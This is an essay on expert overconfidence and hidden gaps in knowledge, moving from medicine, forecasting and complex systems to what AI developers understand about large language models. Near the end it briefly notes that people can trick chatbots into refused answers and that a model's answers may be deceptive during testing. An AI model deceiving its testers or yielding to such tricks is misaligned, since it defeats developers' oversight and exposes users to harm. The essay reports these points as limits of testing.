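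Physicians' confidence may not fall much when cases get harder. In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013, physicians diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the difficult ones, while their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. CFA Institute's *What Do Experts Really Know?* (2024) mentions the study but gives their confidence on the difficult cases as about 70%. The researchers wrote the cases and made some of them difficult on purpose, so the 5.8% does not measure how often doctors diagnose difficult patients correctly in practice.

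Neither Han and Dunning nor McIntosh and colleagues found that people who knew more were less confident when they were wrong. McIntosh and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers was about equal at every level of knowledge, and Han and Dunning found that it was equal or higher among experts.

The two studies seem to disagree about resolution. McIntosh and colleagues found that people who knew more were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but they compared average confidence in the right answers with average confidence in the wrong ones, as Yates' separation does. Someone can widen the gap between those averages by becoming more confident in the answers she was already surest of, without getting any better at telling which are right. The studies also tested different kinds of people, since the British participants were members of the public, not specialists.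 And knowing more may not always help, because Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, found that people who learn better are slightly worse at monitoring their own learning.

People may be overconfident partly because they judge an answer by the evidence they have and forget about the evidence they don't have. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed this and found that people answering trivia questions were less overconfident if they thought more about what they didn't know. Asking people to list unknowns before stating their confidence lowered it mainly on subjects where they had been overconfident. Listing unknowns is better than general modesty, which lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, although experts can list only the unknowns that occur to them.

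### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can also test how well people judge their own knowledge by looking for overclaiming, such as claiming to know invented terms. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who feel like experts overclaim more, even after controlling for their actual knowledge.

In one study, 100 people rated how much they knew about personal finance and about 15 financial terms. Three of the terms ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit") were fictitious, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports that 93% claimed some knowledge of at least one of these three, and that people who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the fictitious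 terms.

In another study, the researchers warned some participants that the list contained invented terms. The warning made people more cautious, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the others, so they weren't just showing off.

To test whether feeling knowledgeable makes people claim knowledge they don't have, the researchers gave participants an easy geography quiz about famous American cities, a hard one about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz taught participants nothing new but made them feel knowledgeable. Those who took it were then more likely than the others to say they knew of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

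These studies were about people who consider themselves experts, so the headline of Fradera's (2015) report on them, *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, goes too far. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) looked at real knowledge and found the opposite effect, with people overclaiming less the more they knew about a subject. They found this when they combined 17 studies, when they compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and when they experimentally gave people expertise.

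Knowledge best protected people from claiming to know invented terms when they also felt like experts, as most real experts do. Atir and colleagues call the protection modest. They also found that people who knew more judged the terms more automatically, while people who knew less tended to deliberate and may have persuaded themselves that they had heard of an invented term. A cardiologist doesn't need to think about whether she has heard of a common heart drug, so an invented name probably seems strange to her immediately. A student may notice that the name ends like other drug names and decide that it sounds familiar.

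These results agree with those from the psychology and law course, whose students claimed to know invented legal concepts by the end of the semester. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that those students still overclaimed more two years later. They found the same pattern in finance. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) reports that after a semester of introductory finance, students claimed 56% more knowledge of invented financial terms, compared with 8% more among students in a class on another subject. People randomly assigned to a short lesson on GPS also claimed to know more invented GPS terms than people who had a different lesson.

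Atir and Dunning give two reasons why students overestimate what they know. Students come to see themselves as experts, and they learn just enough to guess what an unfamiliar term might mean. For example, a beginner in finance can work out a plausible meaning for "annualized credit," which sounds like nonsense to someone who knows no finance.

Overclaiming may therefore rise early in learning and fall later, which would make claim A false for beginners and true for people who continue. Nobody has followed the same people from their first course to a career, so this is a guess from separate studies.

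In *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning also found in seven studies that people claim to know more invented terms when the rest of the list is familiar. An invented term such as "reversed index" seems like something one must know when it is listed with "bond" and "debt", but not when it is listed with less familiar terms such as "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". An expert reading a report about her own field sees familiar terms throughout, so she may be at some risk of claiming knowledge she doesn't have, even though her expertise protects her.

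### Narrow ranges

Experts can also show overconfidence through overprecision, which means giving too narrow a range for a numerical answer. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2008), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv tested whether expertise reduces overprecision. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and computer industry professionals to give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The questions covered both the university and the computer industry, so each group was expert on only one subject.

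Experts and novices were about equally overconfident in the ranges they estimated. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the novices' ranges did.

Suppose a company has 40,000 employees. A student guesses between 5,000 and 30,000, and a professional guesses between 42,000 and 50,000. Both ranges miss the true number, so both people get the same score for calibration. But a plan based on the professional's range would be off by at most 10,000, while one based on the student's could be off by 35,000. It is reasonable to prefer the professional's estimate but not to treat her range as a guarantee, since a company that relied on it to build a canteen for at least 42,000 people would overspend.

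McKenzie and his colleagues also asked experts and novices to predict how the two groups would compare. Both groups correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges and be closer to the truth, but they wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. Experts and the people who consult them may therefore trust experts' ranges too much.

Physicists have also underestimated their own uncertainty, although they calculate it with great care. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared the ranges that physicists had published for constants such as the speed of light with later, better measurements. The later values fell outside the published ranges considerably more often than they should have. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The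 value is now 299,792.458, so he was wrong by about four times the uncertainty he stated.

Birge's value for the speed of light was wrong by only one part in 18,000, an accuracy very few experts in other fields have matched, but he still underestimated his uncertainty. A physicist can estimate random errors by repeating a measurement and seeing how much the results vary, but repetition won't reveal a problem in the apparatus that shifts every result in the same direction. Even people who are excellent at calculating the errors they know about can state too small an uncertainty, because they leave out problems that nobody has thought of.

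### Forecasts about politics and society

Physicists eventually found out that they had been overprecise, but experts on politics often avoid this by making vague predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He had them give probabilities to specific outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at about the same rate.

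In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that experts forecasting political and economic events did little better on average than someone who gave each possibility an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they considered certain or nearly certain did not.

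Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and foxes, who combine ideas from many sources and often change their minds. The hedgehogs were less accurate and more overconfident than the foxes. They did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty, where they may have used their extra knowledge to find more arguments for what they already believed.

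Political experts do know their subjects, and they easily out-forecast a group of Berkeley undergraduates whom Tetlock gave short summaries of each topic. An expert on Nigeria can describe its parties, courts and armed forces accurately without being able to say who will govern it in ten years, and perhaps nobody can. The experts' mistake was to answer questions of that kind confidently.

Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran two forecasting tournaments for *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), with 86 teams of social scientists in the first and 120 in the second. After seeing past data, the teams predicted monthly changes in US life satisfaction, political polarization, racial bias and similar measures over the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the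 public.

This shows that the scientists couldn't predict these trends well, but a poor forecast supports claim B only if the forecaster expected it to be accurate. The tournaments also contain some evidence in favour of experts, since teams were more accurate if they had expertise on the subject they were predicting. Teams were also more accurate if they used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

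### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are one of the best-calibrated groups of experts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, compared the probabilities given by American forecasters with what happened. It rained on about 30% of the occasions when they had said there was a 30% chance, and the match was similarly close for other probabilities.

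These forecasters show that experts can judge the limits of their knowledge very accurately. Their accuracy is also evidence against the simplest version of claim C, that complexity makes overconfidence worse. The atmosphere is a complex system, and forecasters know they can't predict it perfectly, so they give probabilities that allow for this.

Feedback is probably the main reason weather forecasters are well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a probability of rain for tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained, and nobody can argue about the result. She also makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. Suppose she says 90% when she should say 70%. After 20 such forecasts, it will have rained about 14 times instead of 18. A well-calibrated forecaster would see 14 or fewer rainy days only about 1% of the time, so she soon has good reason to think something is wrong.

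An expert who predicts whether governments will fall within ten years could make a mistake and need decades to notice it. Even then, she might say that she was nearly right or that an unforeseeable event had interfered. Physicians have more chances to discover their mistakes because they see many patients, but a patient with a wrong diagnosis may get better anyway or go to another doctor, so the first doctor never learns of the error.

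Experts also respond to what other people reward. Dinerstein, a physician, points out that exams often give marks for right answers and take none away for wrong ones, and that patients don't want a doctor whose final answer is "I don't know". Weather forecasters can admit uncertainty more easily because their audience expects a percentage.

Good feedback on one kind of question may not help with another. A forecaster who is well calibrated about rain has had thousands of chances to correct herself, but perhaps none of them involved a flood that happens once in 500 years. Before trusting an expert's confidence, we should therefore ask how many similar judgments she has made and how soon she found out whether they were right, which is often more useful to know than her degree or years of experience.

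### Experts outside their field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for people who are competent in one field but judge questions in another field where they lack competence. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he argues that trespassers usually lack either the other field's evidence or the skills to evaluate it, and that thinking about this should make experts more modest. Socrates found that the craftsmen he questioned made the same mistake.

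Dinerstein gives three examples of Nobel laureates who spoke outside their expertise. Linus Pauling, a chemist, made claims for vitamin C that went far beyond what he was qualified to judge. Kary Mullis, who won the prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, did not believe that HIV causes AIDS. Nikolaas Tinbergen, who won for his work on animal behaviour, used his Nobel lecture to suggest that a lack of maternal warmth causes autism. These examples are memorable because the speakers were eminent, but they can't show how common the problem is, since laureates who declined to comment are not remembered for it.

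Experts have trouble noticing when they are judging questions outside their expertise. In their own field, they have years of experience of being right and know which objections are serious. In a new field, they may feel just as competent because they don't know enough to see what they are missing, and their reputation may discourage people from correcting them. They may also believe that their skills carry over, which is sometimes true. For example, a statistician may find an error in a medical paper but not know that doctors stopped using the treatment years ago.

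Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about a subject, such as biology, overclaimed knowledge of that subject specifically. This suggests that knowing one subject doesn't automatically make people overconfident about all others. The risk may be greatest in neighbouring fields, which experts can easily mistake for part of their own.

Experts can't always avoid trespassing, because many important questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybrid questions. Whether to close schools during an epidemic, for example, depends on how the disease spreads, what children lose by staying at home and how to weigh one harm against another. Any single expert who answers the whole question is trespassing, including an epidemiologist. Experts from different fields can answer it together, provided each says which parts they are taking on trust.

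When experts make judgments outside their field, the harm also depends on what that field's specialists can do that outsiders can't. Tetlock found that experts forecast events outside their specialty about as accurately as the specialists did. An outsider who makes long-range political forecasts therefore gives up little accuracy, because the specialists' own forecasts aren't very accurate. An equally confident outsider could kill someone in medicine or engineering, where specialists can do things that outsiders can't.

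## Why complex systems conceal gaps in knowledge

Claim C, that complexity makes overconfidence worse, is true only if experts' ignorance grows more than their doubt as systems become more complex. At least five features of complex systems could cause this, though some hide ignorance much better than others.

### How complexity can hide ignorance

A system of 30 parts has 435 pairs of parts, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups of two or more. An engineer who tested the interactions in one group per second would need 34 years to test them all. She can finish checking the individual parts, though, and a list of 30 working parts looks like a complete understanding of the system, even though it doesn't show which combinations she has never considered.

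Around 1989, for example, David Bailey and his colleagues in Canada were studying how alcohol affects people taking felodipine, a blood pressure drug. They used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol, and found far more of the drug in their volunteers' blood than they expected. The juice was the cause. Doctors knew about both the drug and the juice, but had no reason to consider them together. However, engineers often design systems so that the parts affect each other at only a few points, so the billion is an upper limit on what an expert could be missing.

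**Sensitivity to starting conditions.** In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Suppose a forecaster's error starts at a millionth of the possible range and doubles every day. After 10 days it is only 0.1% of the range, but after 20 days it is as large as the range. If she tests her model over 10 days, she will find it almost perfect and may trust its 30-day forecasts too.

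Sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions makes complex systems hard to predict, but experts can easily expose this gap in their knowledge once they suspect it. Weather services, for example, run the same model many times from slightly different starting points and see how soon the forecasts diverge. Experts who know about this sensitivity therefore have little excuse for overconfidence.

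Delayed feedback can conceal gaps in knowledge. Chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases didn't burn and weren't poisonous, and decades of use confirmed both. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't publish their argument that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere until 1974. Before then, anyone who judged CFCs by their results would have grown surer every year that they were safe. Slow feedback also harms the calibration of political forecasters, but they at least know they are waiting for a result, which people using refrigerators in 1950 did not.

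Governments had tried to keep unemployment low by raising total spending, and strong statistical evidence showed that spending and employment rise together. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this policy would undermine itself. People would come to expect rising prices and move into jobs that could last only while the extra money kept flowing, or perhaps only while it flowed faster and faster. Whether or not he was right about unemployment, no economist could have learned from the old data how people would adapt to a new policy, because nobody had adapted to it yet.

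Adaptation can also make it impossible to tell whether a prediction was right. If health officials predict a severe epidemic and people respond by staying at home, cases could be low because the officials were wrong or because staying at home prevented infections.

Short records can hide the risk of rare events. Suppose a river has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a catastrophic flood, and engineers have 50 years of records. The chance that those records contain no such flood is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. If the river could never flood that badly, the chance would be 100%, so a record with no catastrophic floods barely helps the engineers tell a dangerous river from a safe one. By the usual 95% standard, they can rule out only a yearly chance above about 6%. Someone could therefore take all the data into account and still mistake a dangerous river for a safe one.

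Longer records can help reveal gaps in knowledge. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, geologists had found sand on the plain north of the plant that a tsunami had carried far inland in the year 869. The sand revealed a gap that a century of tide measurements had not.

### Bathtubs and department stores

Delays often arise because something accumulates, as CFCs did in the atmosphere. John Sterman of MIT and his colleagues have tested whether people understand accumulation, using systems so simple that nothing else could confuse them. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

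Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96% correctly identifying when the most people entered the store and 95% when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and only 31% when the fewest were. Finding when the most people were inside requires no calculation. The number inside rises as long as more people are entering than leaving, so it peaks where the two lines cross, at minute 13. The most common wrong answer was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

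In another experiment, 282 students drew how the number of people in the store would change over time, and 54% drew the right pattern. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of either the line for people entering or the difference between the two lines. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total moves in the same way as the flow into it.

The heuristic that a total rises and falls with the net flow into it is wrong, but it can give right answers for decades. If the net flow grows exponentially, as *e*^(*gt*), the total grows as *e*^(*gt*)/*g*, which has the same shape. The US national debt and the yearly deficit that adds to it rose together between 1950 and 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. Someone who thought the debt would fall whenever the deficit fell could have watched both for years without discovering the mistake. The same reasoning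 leads people to think that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere will stop rising when emissions stop rising. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so emissions would have had to fall by about half before concentrations stopped rising. Sterman and Booth Sweeney report in *Public Understanding of Global Warming* that many people also expect temperatures to fall as soon as emissions do.

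Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help much. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) gave 180 medical students and 180 other students the same graph with various labels, such as fluids entering and leaving a patient. Overall, 29% of the medical students found the maximum, compared with 13% of the others, but mainly because they did better on the non-medical problems. About two-thirds of those who saw the department store version found the maximum, compared with 6.5% of those who saw a version about blood glucose. Perhaps their medical knowledge got in the way, since a real body regulates glucose in ways that the graph left out. The medical students had only 1.5 years of medical training on average, so experienced doctors might do better.

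A store with one entrance and one exit is not a complex system, so these experiments can't show that complexity causes the errors. They suggest that people bring a faulty rule to complex systems, where dozens of totals may accumulate at once and nobody corrects the rule. Correction worked in an earlier experiment that Brunstein and colleagues describe. Researchers told people after each attempt whether their answers were right, and the share of correct answers about the total rose from 20% on the first attempt to 83% on the ninth.

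### Hayek and the prediction of patterns

Hayek thought economists had come to treat the causes they could measure as the only ones that matter. Physicists can usually measure whatever is important in their theories, but economists can measure only some of the causes of what happens in a market. His example was unemployment, which he explained as a mismatch between the goods people want and the goods workers are producing. Nobody can measure how far wages and prices are from the levels that would remove this mismatch, so a false theory could have better statistical support than a true one. If he was right, the gap in economists' knowledge is hidden because their models leave out the unmeasured causes and still look complete.

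Hayek borrowed a distinction from the scientist Warren Weaver. In unorganised complexity, the result depends only on the properties of the parts and how common they are, so statistics can replace knowledge of each part. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the parts connect. A market price depends on what millions of buyers and sellers each know about their own circumstances, and nobody can gather all of that knowledge in one place. Hayek concluded that we can predict only patterns in such systems. Someone watching a ball game soon learns which kinds of moves to expect, but she would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles throughout the game to predict the winner.

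Hayek insisted that predictions of patterns can still be wrong. He said his theory of unemployment would be false if a general rise in wages caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant. He preferred such limited knowledge to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

We can't easily tell in advance which complex systems allow us to predict only general patterns rather than individual events. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published an early attempt to calculate the weather from the equations of physics. His method gave a rise in air pressure of 145 millibars in six hours, when the real pressure had hardly changed. Forecasters now predict individual storms days ahead, though someone reading Richardson's result at the time could reasonably have concluded that nobody ever would.

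People who make this argument can also use it to shield their own claims from criticism. Hayek called his explanation of unemployment correct while admitting that he had no numbers to support it. If economists can't measure the important causes, that is a reason to doubt his explanation as well as theirs.

### Predicting children's lives

Hayek thought prediction would be fairly easy if someone could collect all the relevant facts. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes from a very large collection of facts. Their Fragile Families Challenge gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables per family, covering the child's life from birth to age 9.

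The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", whether the family had lost its home through eviction, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training scheme. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and used them to build their models. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using this formula:

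R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. NICHD (2024), the US research institute for child health, gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.19, the typical error is still 90% as large as if the team had given every child the average grade. With 0.05, it is 97% as large. *The InterModel Vigorish* warns against comparing the scores too closely, because scores of this kind are hard to compare between outcomes that differ greatly in frequency. It notes that about 6% of families in the training data had experienced eviction, but 21% had experienced a layoff.

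A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best teams and better than many of the others. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age 9.

The teams used many methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Someone who saw only the predictions might have mistaken this agreement for knowledge, when the teams were all missing the same things.

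Researchers had already published more than 750 articles using these data, and Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that work with the poor predictions. Social scientists may understand children's lives badly. Prediction may be a bad test of understanding, since someone can establish what causes poverty without being able to say who will be poor. Or their understanding may be correct but not explain why individual lives are so hard to predict. Only the first explanation supports claim C, and only if the researchers had expected to predict better.

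Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). One girl's father died after the age-9 data were collected, and her grades fell. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

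The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the variation among people who look identical in the data and the square of the model's error about their average. Suppose that children with identical data have an average grade of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The expected squared error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A better model with the same data could remove only the 0.04.

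Collecting more variables can reduce the variation, but it makes the averages harder to learn. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert narrowed the list to 1,000 variables, a model that considered only single variables and pairs would have to estimate 500,500 numbers. The teams had grades for 2,121 children to learn from. The number of interactions therefore also limits what researchers can learn from a very large dataset, although they can calculate this limit in advance.

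### A microprocessor as a test

Even complete data may not reveal how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand at every level. They simulated the chip as it started three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), recorded what each of its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) did, and analysed the recordings with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

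"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated microprocessor running three video games. The researchers first disabled its transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a small part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game happened to need a job that another didn't. Someone who saw only the test results could wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

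Other methods also produced findings that looked like real ones:

- Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as some neurons respond to light, but none of those that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct connection with brightness.
- The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation and said little about how it worked.
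- A standard statistical test for which regions influence which found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the registers, which store other numbers.
- A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both exist, but finding them explains very little about how the chip processes information.

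This is good evidence for one part of claim C. The methods failed by giving plausible answers, so a researcher who didn't already know how the chip works would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing. Neuroscientists can't check their findings against a wiring diagram that explains the brain.

But a brain is very different from a chip, and Jonas and Kording say we should be cautious about generalising. They also think their methods would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat one operation at a time. The experiment tested methods rather than the neuroscientists who use them, and working neuroscientists might well have doubted that the chip had a Donkey Kong transistor.

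The same chip is also evidence against a simple version of C, because electrical engineering students learn how such chips work. They start from the design, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form larger units such as adders. The difficulty came from working backwards, as researchers also do when they try to explain artificial neural networks.

### Accidents that nobody foresaw

People don't always understand the systems they design. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve was no longer receiving the electrical signal to open, but the operators thought this meant that the valve had closed. A reading from another instrument led them to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core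 melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this accident the starting point of *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious, unforeseen accidents however careful their operators are, because they have two features. Their parts interact in ways that people don't expect or can't see, and they are tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to another. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. Perrow thought that nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft have both features. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often.

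Perrow's argument supports the claim that complex systems conceal gaps in knowledge. The operators at Three Mile Island failed to predict the accident, and they also had a false explanation that fitted most of what their instruments showed, so they felt no need to look for another. Perrow added that safety devices can make things worse, since each one is a new part that can interact with the others.

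Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, made the best-known reply to Perrow. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. These seemed to have the features that worried Perrow but had very few serious accidents. On a carrier, crews train constantly, several people watch the same operation, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if something looks wrong. The organisations also encouraged people to report their own mistakes, which reveals gaps in knowledge while they are still small.

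Commercial aviation has one of the best safety records. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airliners became much more complex over that time, so complexity can't make any fixed rate of serious accidents unavoidable. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any system that turns out to be safe was less tightly coupled than it looked.

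But an organisation can have a good safety record without having found the gaps in its knowledge. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a series of dangerous incidents that officials had often played down. The kind of accident Perrow described also still happens in aviation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after faulty readings from a single sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly.

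Aviation also offers more chances to discover problems than many complex systems do. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a bad combination of parts usually shows up first as a minor incident that someone survives and reports. The designers of a new type of reactor can adopt airlines' training and reporting rules, but with only two or three reactors in operation, they have far less experience to learn from.

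### When the total is easier than the parts

Experts sometimes know what matters about a system even if they know almost nothing about its parts. Nobody can track the molecules in a litre of air, but an engineer can predict its pressure extremely accurately because random differences between molecules cancel out. Adding more parts makes the total easier to predict. For example, the number of heads in 100 coin tosses typically differs from 50 by about 5, or 10%. In a million tosses, it typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, or 0.1%.

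Hayek accepted this for unorganised complexity, but it can also be true of systems whose parts are connected. Climate scientists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2050, but they can calculate how much extra heat greenhouse gases trap, which limits how the average temperature can change. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. After they allowed for the projections' mistaken assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming.

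This also affects how to interpret the Fragile Families results. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals within each group vary widely. A government deciding how many school places or hospital beds to provide may need only the averages, but a social worker deciding about one child needs more than an average.

Totals are much less reliable when the parts move together. If any two of *n* parts have a correlation of ρ, and each part has a standard deviation of *s*, the standard deviation of their average is *s*√(1/*n* + ρ(1 − 1/*n*)). For 10,000 independent mortgages, this is a hundredth of *s*. With a correlation of only 0.04, it is about a fifth of *s*, or 20 times as large, and adding more mortgages hardly reduces it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks and rating agencies assumed that mortgages in different parts of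 the United States would mostly fail independently. While house prices were rising almost everywhere, few borrowers defaulted, so the records contained little evidence of how many might default together.

Complexity alone is not evidence that experts are ignorant of what matters. A life insurer can set its prices without knowing which customers will die this year, though its calculations would fail if they all caught the same disease. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know that one valve was stuck open.

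## What AI developers know about their own systems

The engineers who designed Three Mile Island had drawings of every valve, and the developers of a large AI model can likewise list every number inside it. But nobody chose those numbers one by one, and nobody can say what most of them do. Many developers openly admit this. The cases in which developers were surer than they should have been mostly involve tests and forecasts rather than the insides of models.

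### What developers choose and what training produces

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the architecture (the layout of the calculations), the type of data and the training procedure. The model's parameters, the numbers used in its calculations, start out random, so at first it produces gibberish. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and an algorithm slightly adjusts all the parameters to make the real next word more probable. This is repeated an enormous number of times. In later training, developers reward the model for good answers and completed tasks.

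Developers fully understand each adjustment that training makes to a model's parameters, because they can calculate it, but they can't read off what billions of parameters do together. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that when a model summarises a document, developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses some words over others. He compared training to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but don't determine the exact structure that results.

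Amodei went too far when he called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. But by then they had seen a great many patients take the same drug, while AI developers release new models every few months.

Developers know much more about averages. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss, a number that is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that really come next:

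L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The researchers estimated the other constants from their results. Their estimate of α was 0.34, which means that doubling the number of parameters shrinks the middle term by about 21%. OpenAI used the same approach to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

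Developers can predict a language model's loss without tracing its internal computations, much as one can predict the pressure of a litre of air without tracking its molecules. A lower loss means the model predicts text better on average, but nobody can calculate from it whether the model will give a particular patient dangerous advice. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict.

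Researchers have been too precise even about the averages. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit in 2024, they found that the published ranges for the constants were far too narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably used fewer than 500. The cause was apparently a technical error in the fitting rather than deliberate exaggeration, but the ranges had remained in a very widely used paper for two years.

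Developers know that testing leaves gaps in their knowledge of a model, and they are least sure how it will act in situations unlike those they have tested. People can trick chatbots into giving answers they should refuse, and Amodei notes that the only way to discover such a trick is to try it. Testing is even less reliable for detecting deception, because it relies on the model's answers, which may be deceptive. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

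### How much interpretability explains

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. They first looked at single neurons, the small units of calculation in a network, and found a few that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car. Most responded to unrelated words and ideas. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition.

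Researchers can partly undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a technique for finding combinations of neurons that correspond to a single concept, or feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

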